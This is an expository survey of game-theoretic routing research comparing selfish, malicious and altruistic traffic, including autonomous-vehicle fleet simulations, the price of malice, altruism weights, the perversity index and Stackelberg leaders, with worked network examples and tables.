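Human drivers learn only from their own trips. After each trip, a driver's new estimate of the travel time on that route is 80 per cent the old estimate and 20 per cent the latest travel time. Each driver also has a fixed preference for one of the two routes, and picks a route at random on a tenth of days. After 200 days, a fleet replaces some of the drivers. Each day, the fleet chooses its routes knowing exactly how many humans will take each one. The researchers compared travel times on days 301 to 400 with those on days 101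 to 200, for fleet shares from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Fleet | Effect of a small fleet | Effect of a large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Fleet faster, humans slower | Both faster, humans gain more |
| Social | Fleet slower, humans faster | Optimal total; both faster if the fleet is very large |
| Altruistic | Fleet slower, humans faster | Humans faster, at a very high cost to the fleet |
| Malicious | Fleet faster, humans slower | Oscillations, both slower |
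| Disruptive | Fleet faster, humans slower | Oscillations, both slower |

All changes are relative to the travel times before the fleet arrived. The disruptive fleet in these simulations gave nine times as much weight to slowing the humans as to its own travel time, which helps explain why it behaved much like the malicious one.

The most troubling result is that a small fleet can harm human drivers even when its controller has no hostile intent. According to the simulation's formulas, before the fleet arrives, about 664 drivers take route A, which takes 13.8 minutes, and the rest take route B, which takes 17.6, for an average of 15.1. Some drivers prefer B even though it is slower, which keeps A from filling up. If everyone cared only about time, about 755 would take A and every trip would last 16.4 minutes. The lowest possible average is 14.8 minutes, with about 600 drivers on A, so the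 drivers' preferences happen to bring traffic close to the optimum.

A selfish fleet of 100 vehicles has no preference for B and sends every vehicle over A. Some humans move to B in response, but A still ends up with more traffic than before. The fleet's trips take 14.2 minutes, almost a minute less than the old average. The average for the remaining humans rises by about 15 seconds, and the overall average also rises.

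As the fleet grows, its vehicles increasingly delay one another on A, so it sends more of them over B. Once it uses B more than the human drivers do, A becomes emptier than before and the humans benefit. Jamróz and colleagues estimate that this happens when the fleet makes up about 25 per cent of the traffic. Above that share, the fleet still saves time, but the humans save more.

A small malicious fleet also takes route A, where one extra vehicle delays the human drivers by about 18 minutes in total, compared with about 5 on B. The most harmful route is also the fastest, as in Pigou's network, so nobody could tell a small malicious fleet from a selfish one by its routes. A large malicious fleet pushes so many humans onto B that an extra vehicle does more harm there, and the fleet starts chasing the humans between routes.

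The harm a selfish fleet does to human drivers depends on how strongly personal taste influences their choice of route, and on how heavy the traffic is. When Jamróz and colleagues weakened the influence of taste, a selfish fleet tended to help everyone, especially if it was large. When they strengthened it, the fleet gained more and the humans tended to lose slightly. The fleet also gained at the humans' expense in light traffic, but in very heavy traffic it made little difference whether a vehicle belonged to the fleet.

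Jamróz and colleagues expect fleets to find even more opportunities in real cities, which have many routes and irregular traffic. But they acknowledge that their fleet predicts human choices perfectly, which no real operator could do, and that the human drivers have no access to traffic information. Better-informed drivers would be harder to exploit.

### Vehicles that have to learn

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, dropped the assumption of perfect prediction. They simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör, with two origins, two destinations and three routes between each origin and destination, then replaced 377 of the drivers with autonomous vehicles. Each vehicle had its own neural network and learned by trial and error, without communicating with the others, so these vehicles are closer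 to the uncoordinated malicious users of Karakostas and Viglas than to a fleet with one controller.

Vehicles that minimised their own travel time reduced it by 4.6 per cent, while the human drivers' time rose by 0.7 per cent. Three other objectives that included the vehicle's own time had almost the same effect. The rise in the human drivers' time is consistent with the harm from small selfish fleets at the river crossing, but it is small for an average of three runs.

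When almost a third of the vehicles were malicious, they raised the human drivers' travel time by 5.4 per cent and their own by 36 per cent. The ratio of the selfish drivers' delay with malice to their delay without it is only about 1.05. A single controller might do more harm, since it could coordinate the vehicles and might find better routes than they learned separately.

In another run, the vehicles aimed only to minimise the average travel time of all traffic, but that average rose by 7 per cent. The vehicles' own travel time rose by 23 per cent, while the humans' fell by only 0.3 per cent. Akman and colleagues take this to suggest that such behaviour is hard to learn in their setting. A likely reason is that one vehicle's route barely changes the average, so the vehicle gets little information about whether it chose well. Vehicles that gave equal weight to their own time and everyone's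 did not have this problem.

### Hostility as a way to win customers

Jamróz and colleagues found a commercial motive for running a malicious fleet when they let drivers join or leave it. Drivers considered switching if they expected to gain more than a minute, and the researchers varied how much drivers valued not having to drive. Malicious and disruptive fleets ended up with the largest market shares across a range of settings, and the fleet's initial size made little difference. Drivers decide whether to join by comparing the fleet with driving themselves, so an operator can attract customers by making driving worse.

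*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) examines an operator that chooses its routing to maximise market share. In most realistic cases, the strategy congests routes at random, much as the secret coin toss does on two links. Travel times on a route then cluster around two values, one for days when the fleet uses it and one for days when it doesn't. Human drivers can't tell in advance which kind of day it will be, and they can expect to do better by joining the fleet.

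## Altruistic counterparts of the price of malice

The formula that Babaioff and colleagues use for the price of malice works just as well for traffic that wants to help. Suppose a small share ε of the selfish traffic turns altruistic instead of malicious, and let A(ε) be the average delay of the drivers who stay selfish. The mirror image of the price of malice is then

altruistic rate = lim (A(ε) − A(0)) / (ε A(0)), as ε → 0

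A value of −1 means that selfish drivers save about 1 per cent of their time when 1 per cent of the traffic turns altruistic. This rate is defined here by analogy with the price of malice and is not an established measure, and its values below are new calculations. Researchers who study altruism in routing games usually compare total delay with the optimum or with the selfish equilibrium.

### A few altruists in Pigou's and Braess's networks

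Here an altruist is a driver who wants to minimize the total delay of all traffic. Each altruist is too small to change any load, so it takes the route with the lowest marginal cost. A malicious driver instead takes the route P with the largest B(P), the extra delay that one more driver on P causes the others.

In Pigou's network, the marginal cost is 2 on the variable link and 1 on the constant one, so altruists take the constant link. The load on the variable link and the selfish drivers' delay both fall to 1 − ε, so the altruistic rate is −1.

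In Braess's network with the shortcut, all selfish drivers take the route s–v–w–t and have a delay of 2. The marginal cost of that route is 4, compared with 3 for each outer route, so altruists split evenly over the outer routes. Each variable link then carries 1 − ε/2, and the selfish drivers' delay is 2 − ε, which gives an altruistic rate of −1/2.

The price of malice is 0 in both networks because a small amount of controlled traffic changes the selfish drivers' delay only if it uses a link they leave empty. Selfish drivers ignore the harm they cause, so here they crowd onto the links where one more driver does the most harm. Malicious drivers choose the same links and take the place of selfish ones. Altruists choose routes where they do little harm, and those routes include links that nobody was using.

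Malicious drivers can also have the larger effect. On the network with two links of latency x and a long route through both, malicious drivers take the long route, and the price of malice is 1. Altruists have no reason to take it, so the altruistic rate is 0. On the network where Babaioff and colleagues found a windfall of d/9, both kinds of driver help. Altruists leave the centre for the outer routes, which relieves both the end links and the middle links. The altruistic rate is −2d/3, so altruists help six times as much as malicious drivers.

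### Whose delay, which aim and which comparison

The price of malice excludes the malicious player's own delay, which is easy to justify, but an altruist's delay is harder to ignore. Suppose the constant link in Pigou's network has latency 1.5. Altruists still take it, and each selfish driver's delay still falls at a rate of 1. But total delay falls only half as fast, because each altruist's trip is longer than before.

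The exact opposite of a malicious driver would minimise the selfish drivers' delay and ignore its own, like the "altruistic" fleet of Jamróz and Kucharski. If the constant link has latency 3, a driver who cares about total delay stays on the variable link, where the marginal cost is 2, and nothing changes. A driver who cares only about others takes the constant link, so the selfish drivers again gain at a rate of 1, but total delay rises at a rate of 1.

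The altruists above take the other drivers' routes as given, as does the malicious player of Babaioff and colleagues. Altruists could instead commit to their routes first, as a Stackelberg leader does, taking into account how the other drivers will respond. Committing first makes no difference in Pigou's and Braess's networks, but in other networks it can determine whether altruists do good or harm.

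Finally, one can compare a game with itself, as the altruistic rate does, or compare two worst cases, as Moscibroda and colleagues did for malice. On parallel links with linear latencies, a fully altruistic share α lowers the worst-case ratio of total delay to the optimum from 4/3 to 4/(3 + α). Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 3/(3 + α), a modest improvement, but not one measured on any particular network. Pigou's network is a worst case without altruists, while a worst case for a share of 0.2 is the network whose variable link has latency 1.25x, where that share has no effect.

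### A little altruism in every driver

Altruism can also come in degrees. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, gave each driver a weight β for the delay it causes others, so that a link with load x costs the driver

ℓ(x) + βxℓ′(x)

Each driver has an altruism weight between 0 (selfish) and 1 (fully altruistic). If every driver's weight is at least β, total delay is at most 1/β times the optimum. This holds on any network, with any number of origins and destinations, as long as xℓ(x) is convex on every link. Without altruism, arbitrarily steep latencies can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

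When all drivers have the same weight, the proof is short. The driver's cost is (1 − β) times the latency plus β times the marginal cost, so an equilibrium x minimises (1 − β)Φ + βC, where Φ is the potential function and C the total delay. Φ never exceeds C, because the area under a latency function that never falls is at most load times latency. If o is the optimal flow, then

βC(x) ≤ (1 − β)Φ(x) + βC(x) ≤ (1 − β)Φ(o) + βC(o) ≤ C(o)

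For linear latencies, Chen and Kempe proved the sharper bound

4/(3 + 2β − β²)

Pigou's network reaches it if the constant link has latency 1 + β. All drivers still take the variable link, because its cost to them at a load of 1 is also 1 + β.

The bound also covers negative weights, which describe spiteful drivers. At β = −1/2 it is about 2.3, and it grows without limit as β approaches −1. A driver with β = −1 would ignore congestion altogether, counting the cost of a link with latency ax + b as just b. Near zero, a weight of 0.01 lowers the bound by about two thirds of 1 per cent, and a weight of −0.01 raises it by as much. Pigou's original network lacks this symmetry, because slight spite has no effect there. The worst case varies smoothly only because the constant link's latency changes with β.

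At low levels, a little altruism in every driver reduces total delay about as much as full altruism in a few. On Pigou's links, total delay falls from 1 to 0.917 if every driver gives a weight of 0.1 to the delay they cause others, and to 0.91 if a tenth of the drivers are full altruists. Total delay reaches its optimum once half the drivers are full altruists, whereas a weight shared by all drivers has to rise to 1.

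Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, point out that the weight need not represent concern for others. If an authority charges each driver a toll equal to the extra delay that driver causes others, a driver who cares little about money behaves like one with a low β. The bounds therefore also show how well such tolls work when drivers respond to them only weakly. The paper supports the use of a linear weight by citing Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, which predicts that an animal will help a relative when the relative's benefit, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the animal's own loss.

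On parallel links with convex latencies, Chen and Kempe showed that the bound of 1/β holds even if β is only the average weight. So if a share α of the drivers are full altruists and the rest are selfish, total delay is at most 1/α times the optimum. Roughgarden proved the same guarantee for Largest Latency First.

For full altruists, this follows from the proof for Largest Latency First. Suppose a link with altruists on it carried more than its optimal load. Its marginal cost would be above the optimal level, and so would every other link's, because altruists choose the link with the lowest marginal cost. No link would then carry less than in the optimum and one would carry more, which is impossible. So no link with altruists is slower than in the optimal flow, which implies the guarantees of 1/α and, for linear latencies, 4/(3 + α). In Largest Latency First the leader must know the optimal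 flow, whereas altruists need to know only the current marginal costs.

### Why altruism can trap a finite number of players

With finitely many players, altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse. Let each player minimise (1 − α) times its own delay plus α times the total delay of all players. For players of equal size and linear latencies, the price of anarchy is exactly

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

The price of anarchy rises from 5/2 when everyone is selfish to 3 when everyone is fully altruistic. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved the upper bound. They weighted a player's own delay by 1 − ξ and the others' delay by ξ, which is the same model with ξ = α/(1 + α), and their bound is (5 − ξ)/(2 − ξ). In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) extended the bound to players who have no regret but need not be at equilibrium, and found a small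 game that reaches it.

Their game is Gairing's ring with three players, where each g-link has latency x and each h-link has latency (1 + α)x, which is 2x under full altruism. If everyone takes the direct route, each player's delay is 3 and the total is 9. If everyone takes the detour, each player's delay is 9 and the total is 27. A player who then switched to its direct route would cut its own delay from 9 to 8 but add 1 to the combined delay of the other two. The total would stay at 27, so a full altruist has no reason to switch.

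With these latencies, each player's direct route is faster than its detour whatever the other two do, so selfish players always reach the optimum. Full altruism therefore triples the delay in the worst equilibrium of this game.

The altruists stay on their detours because the direct routes are busy, and each counts the delay it would cause there. They would have to switch together to improve the outcome. Altruism can also make such a bad equilibrium more robust. If all links have latency x, selfish players leave their detours if they have the slightest doubt about what the others will do, but full altruists strictly prefer to stay because switching alone would raise the total delay from 15 to 16.

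The proof of the upper bound adapts the one for selfish players. Let all latencies be ℓ(x) = x, and let a link have n players in equilibrium and m in the optimum. A player who joins the link has a delay of at most n + 1 there and adds 1 to the delay of each of the n others, which counts with weight α. A player who leaves a link spares the n − 1 others the same amount. Summing over all players gives

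C ≤ Σ [m((1 + α)n + 1) − αn(n − 1)]

For whole numbers, the expression in square brackets is at most (5 + 4α)m²/3 + (1 − α)n²/3. Summing over the links and moving the last term to the left gives the formula.

When players differ in altruism, with weights between α₁ and α₂, Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound of

(5 + 2α₂ + 2α₁)/(2 − α₂ + 2α₁)

For a mixture of selfish players and full altruists, the upper bound is 7. The matching example covers only players with equal weights, so the true value for mixtures may be lower.

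The best equilibrium, by contrast, improves with altruism. When everyone has the same weight α, its total delay is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum. The bound holds because the flow that minimises the game's potential function, (1 − α)Φ + αC, is an equilibrium, and this function always lies between (1 + α)C/2 and C. At α = 1 the optimum is an equilibrium. Someone who could suggest a starting point to altruistic players would therefore gain more from their altruism than someone who must prepare for the worst outcome.

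On parallel links even the worst pure equilibrium improves, because a switch affects only two links and players cannot block each other as they do on the ring. If everyone has the weight α, the price of anarchy for linear latencies is 4/(3 + α). If a share α of the players are full altruists and the rest are selfish, it is at most

(4 − 2α)/(3 − α)

With half the players altruistic, this is 1.2, compared with 1.14 in the nonatomic case. The difference comes from the players' own weight. A selfish player who joins an altruist's link may double its delay, so selfish players may stay on links that are up to twice as slow.

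These improvements vanish if players choose at random. Suppose m players each pick one of m links of latency x with equal probability. This is an equilibrium for any degree of altruism, because all links look the same to everyone. The expected total delay is 2m − 1, almost twice the optimum of m, because players cannot tell which links the others will take.

### The perversity index

Many small drivers cannot trap each other in this way, but a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers can still cause more total delay than a purely selfish one. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) measured this harm with the perversity index. The index is the largest ratio, over a class of games, of the total delay when a share α of drivers is fully altruistic to the total delay when everyone is selfish. Both totals include the altruists' delay.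 Philip Brown and Jason Marden had introduced the index to study tolls that some drivers ignore.

Brown calculated it for series-parallel networks with convex latencies. Let γ be the largest possible ratio of a link's marginal cost to its latency, which is d + 1 for polynomials of degree d. The index is then exactly

1 + (γ − 1) · min(α, 1 − α)

The potential harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic and disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. For a given share, it grows in proportion to γ − 1.

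Three parallel links are enough to produce this harm. Suppose the links have latencies 2, 2x and 1, and half the traffic is altruistic but may not use the third link, perhaps because it consists of self-driving cars not approved for that road. If these drivers were selfish, they would all take the variable link, the other half would take the third link, and every trip would have latency 1, which is also the best possible outcome.

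The altruists see a marginal cost of 2 on the variable link, the same as on the slow constant link, so they may move to the slow link. The other drivers may then leave the third link and fill the variable link again. These drivers' delay is still 1, but the altruists' delay has doubled, and the average has risen from 1 to 1.5. Each altruist expected that moving would save the others as much delay as it added to the altruist's own trip, but other drivers took the altruists' place.

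With exactly these latencies, the harmless outcome is also an equilibrium, but a slight change leaves only the harmful one. If the constant links have latencies 1.99 and 1.01, the altruists strictly prefer the slow link and the selfish drivers strictly prefer the variable one. Total delay is then 1.48 times what it would be if everyone were selfish.

For steeper latencies, the example uses (2x)ᵈ on the variable link and 1 + d on the slow one. The table compares the index with the ordinary price of anarchy.

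| Degree of latencies | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Perversity index at α = 1/2 | Altruistic shares for which the index is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 | 31% to 69% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.5 | 30% to 70% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 3 | 29% to 71% |

The index grows in proportion to d, faster than the price of anarchy does, so for any share strictly between 0 and 1 it exceeds the price of anarchy once latencies are steep enough. The title of Brown's paper refers to this comparison of worst cases and does not mean that a half-altruistic population is usually worse off than a selfish one.

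The upper bound relies on the fact that selfish drivers' delay cannot rise on a series-parallel network. An altruist's delay can rise, but the marginal cost of the altruist's route is no higher than that of the route they would have taken if selfish, and the marginal cost of that selfish route is at most γ times its delay. The total delay is therefore at most (1 − α) + αγ times the selfish total. This bound is far too high when nearly everyone is altruistic, since a fully altruistic population reaches the optimum. Brown therefore proved a separate bound, α + (1 − α)γ, in which the harm shrinks with the selfish share. The lower of the two bounds applies, and they are equal when α = 1/2.

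### When altruists help, hurt or change nothing

The three-link example works only because some drivers are not allowed to use one of the links. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that additional altruists never raise total delay when every driver can use every route of a series-parallel network and latencies are convex polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. If some altruists turned selfish, traffic would shift from the routes that altruists use to the routes that selfish drivers use. The selfish drivers' routes have at least as high a marginal cost, so total delay could not fall.

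Altruism can increase total delay even when all drivers have equal access to the network, if some combination of links is closed to everyone. Hill and Brown describe a network with two links from the origin to a midpoint, two links from there to the destination, and a direct link. Drivers may use only three of the four possible combinations of links through the midpoint. This restriction makes the network behave like Braess's, and total delay rises from 4 to 5 when half the traffic turns altruistic.

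These theorems cover whole classes of networks. A planner with one particular network can use the conditions in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026). Yi and Wei assume that every link has latency kxⁿ + b, with k above 0 and the same n for all links. This includes transport engineers' standard formula but excludes links with constant latency, such as the one in Pigou's example. Under this assumption, the total load on each link is the same in every equilibrium, and so is total delay.

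Altruists help if no route has more human drivers than before the altruists arrived. The altruists could then recreate the old traffic exactly by filling the gaps, so they choose different routes only if the result is at least as good. This condition always holds on networks of parallel links and on chains of such networks.

Suppose each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of the nth power of its traffic. Altruists then change nothing if all routes take the same time when empty. In that case, a route's marginal cost is n + 1 times its delay minus a constant that is the same for every route, so altruists and selfish drivers rank the routes identically. Since a fully altruistic population would reach the optimum, the selfish equilibrium is already optimal.

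Altruists increase total delay, at least in small numbers, if they choose a route that adds more to their own delay than it saves the other drivers. For linear latencies, Yi and Wei give a formula for the case in which all altruists prefer one route that selfish drivers avoid as too slow. It adds the altruists' extra delay on that route to the change in the selfish drivers' delay per unit of altruistic traffic. If the sum is positive, total delay rises. The altruistic rate is the second term divided by the original delay. It leaves out the altruists' own delay, so it can show a gain for selfish drivers even when total delay rises.

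Yi and Wei illustrate this with Braess's network and an additional direct link from s to t. The latencies are

- s→v: 10x + 1, and v→t: 5x + 8
- s→w: 2x + 7, and w→t: 5x + 1
- shortcut between v and w: 3x + 1
- direct link: x + 18.3

Without altruists, every trip takes about 13.9 and nobody uses the direct link. Altruists take the direct link at 18.3 because the lowest marginal cost of any other route is about 18.8. The human drivers gain, with an altruistic rate of about −0.32, but total delay rises slightly.

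The altruists expect to spare the rest of the network at least 18.8 units of delay per unit of traffic, assuming that the other drivers stay where they are. But as altruists leave, some selfish drivers move onto the route through the shortcut, which has the highest marginal cost of all the routes in use. This reduces the saving to about 18.27, just short of the 18.3 that the altruists add. The error is much larger in the three-link example, where altruists expect to save 2 but save only 1.

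The increase in total delay here is less than 0.1 per cent even at its peak, when about 5 per cent of the traffic is altruistic. With a latency of 7x + 11 on the direct link, altruists reduce total delay overall, although over some ranges adding more of them makes no difference. In the version where altruists increase delay, the price of malice is 0 because malicious drivers would take the route through the shortcut, as many selfish drivers already do, so a few altruists increase total delay more than a few malicious drivers would.

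### Altruists, fleets and leaders

Altruistic vehicles could each choose their own route, or one operator could route them all. Yi and Wei proved that with convex latencies both arrangements have the same equilibria, provided the operator chooses at the same time as the human drivers and wants to minimise total delay. This is because total delay is a convex function of the fleet's traffic when the human routes are fixed, so if no single vehicle can reduce it by switching routes, no joint change can either.

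For malicious traffic, coordination makes no difference when latencies are concave, rather than convex as for altruistic traffic. Linear latencies are both convex and concave, so coordination makes no difference to either kind of traffic.

The equivalence depends on the vehicles being very small. On the three-player ring with full altruism, separate players can remain at a total delay of 27, while one operator controlling all three would choose the direct routes and reduce it to 9.

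Yi and Wei conclude that a central planner cannot achieve a better equilibrium merely by coordinating the fleet. This does not apply to a Stackelberg leader, who commits to routes first. Chen and colleagues observed that a leader can send its traffic along the routes that full altruists take in any equilibrium, since the selfish drivers are already in equilibrium around them. Guarantees for altruists therefore also hold for a leader who controls the same share of the traffic and routes it optimally.

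Chen and colleagues did not know whether, conversely, altruists can match the total delay of every leader strategy. The networks above show that they cannot. In the harmful version of Yi and Wei's example, a leader can keep to the selfish drivers' routes and leave total delay unchanged, whereas altruists necessarily raise it. On Brown's three links with latencies 1.99, 2x and 1.01, a leader with half the traffic can keep its vehicles on the variable link, which gives an average delay of 1.01, compared with about 1.5 with altruists.

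A leader can do better than altruists even on parallel links open to everyone, where altruists never do harm. Suppose three links have latencies x/0.6, 0.5 + 1.25x and a constant 1.55. If all drivers are selfish, 0.6 of the traffic takes the first link and 0.4 takes the second, and every trip takes 1. The marginal costs are then 2, 1.5 and 1.55, so altruists with a 0.3 share of the traffic all choose the second link. They replace selfish drivers there, and the traffic on each link stays the same. A leader with the same share could put 0.115 on the third link and the rest on the second. Some selfish drivers would then move from the overused first link to the second, and total delay would fall by about 1 per cent.

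Altruists miss this opportunity because they judge each link by its current marginal cost and ignore the moves their own choice would cause. To exploit it, a leader has to predict those moves, which requires knowing the latency functions at loads well beyond the current ones.
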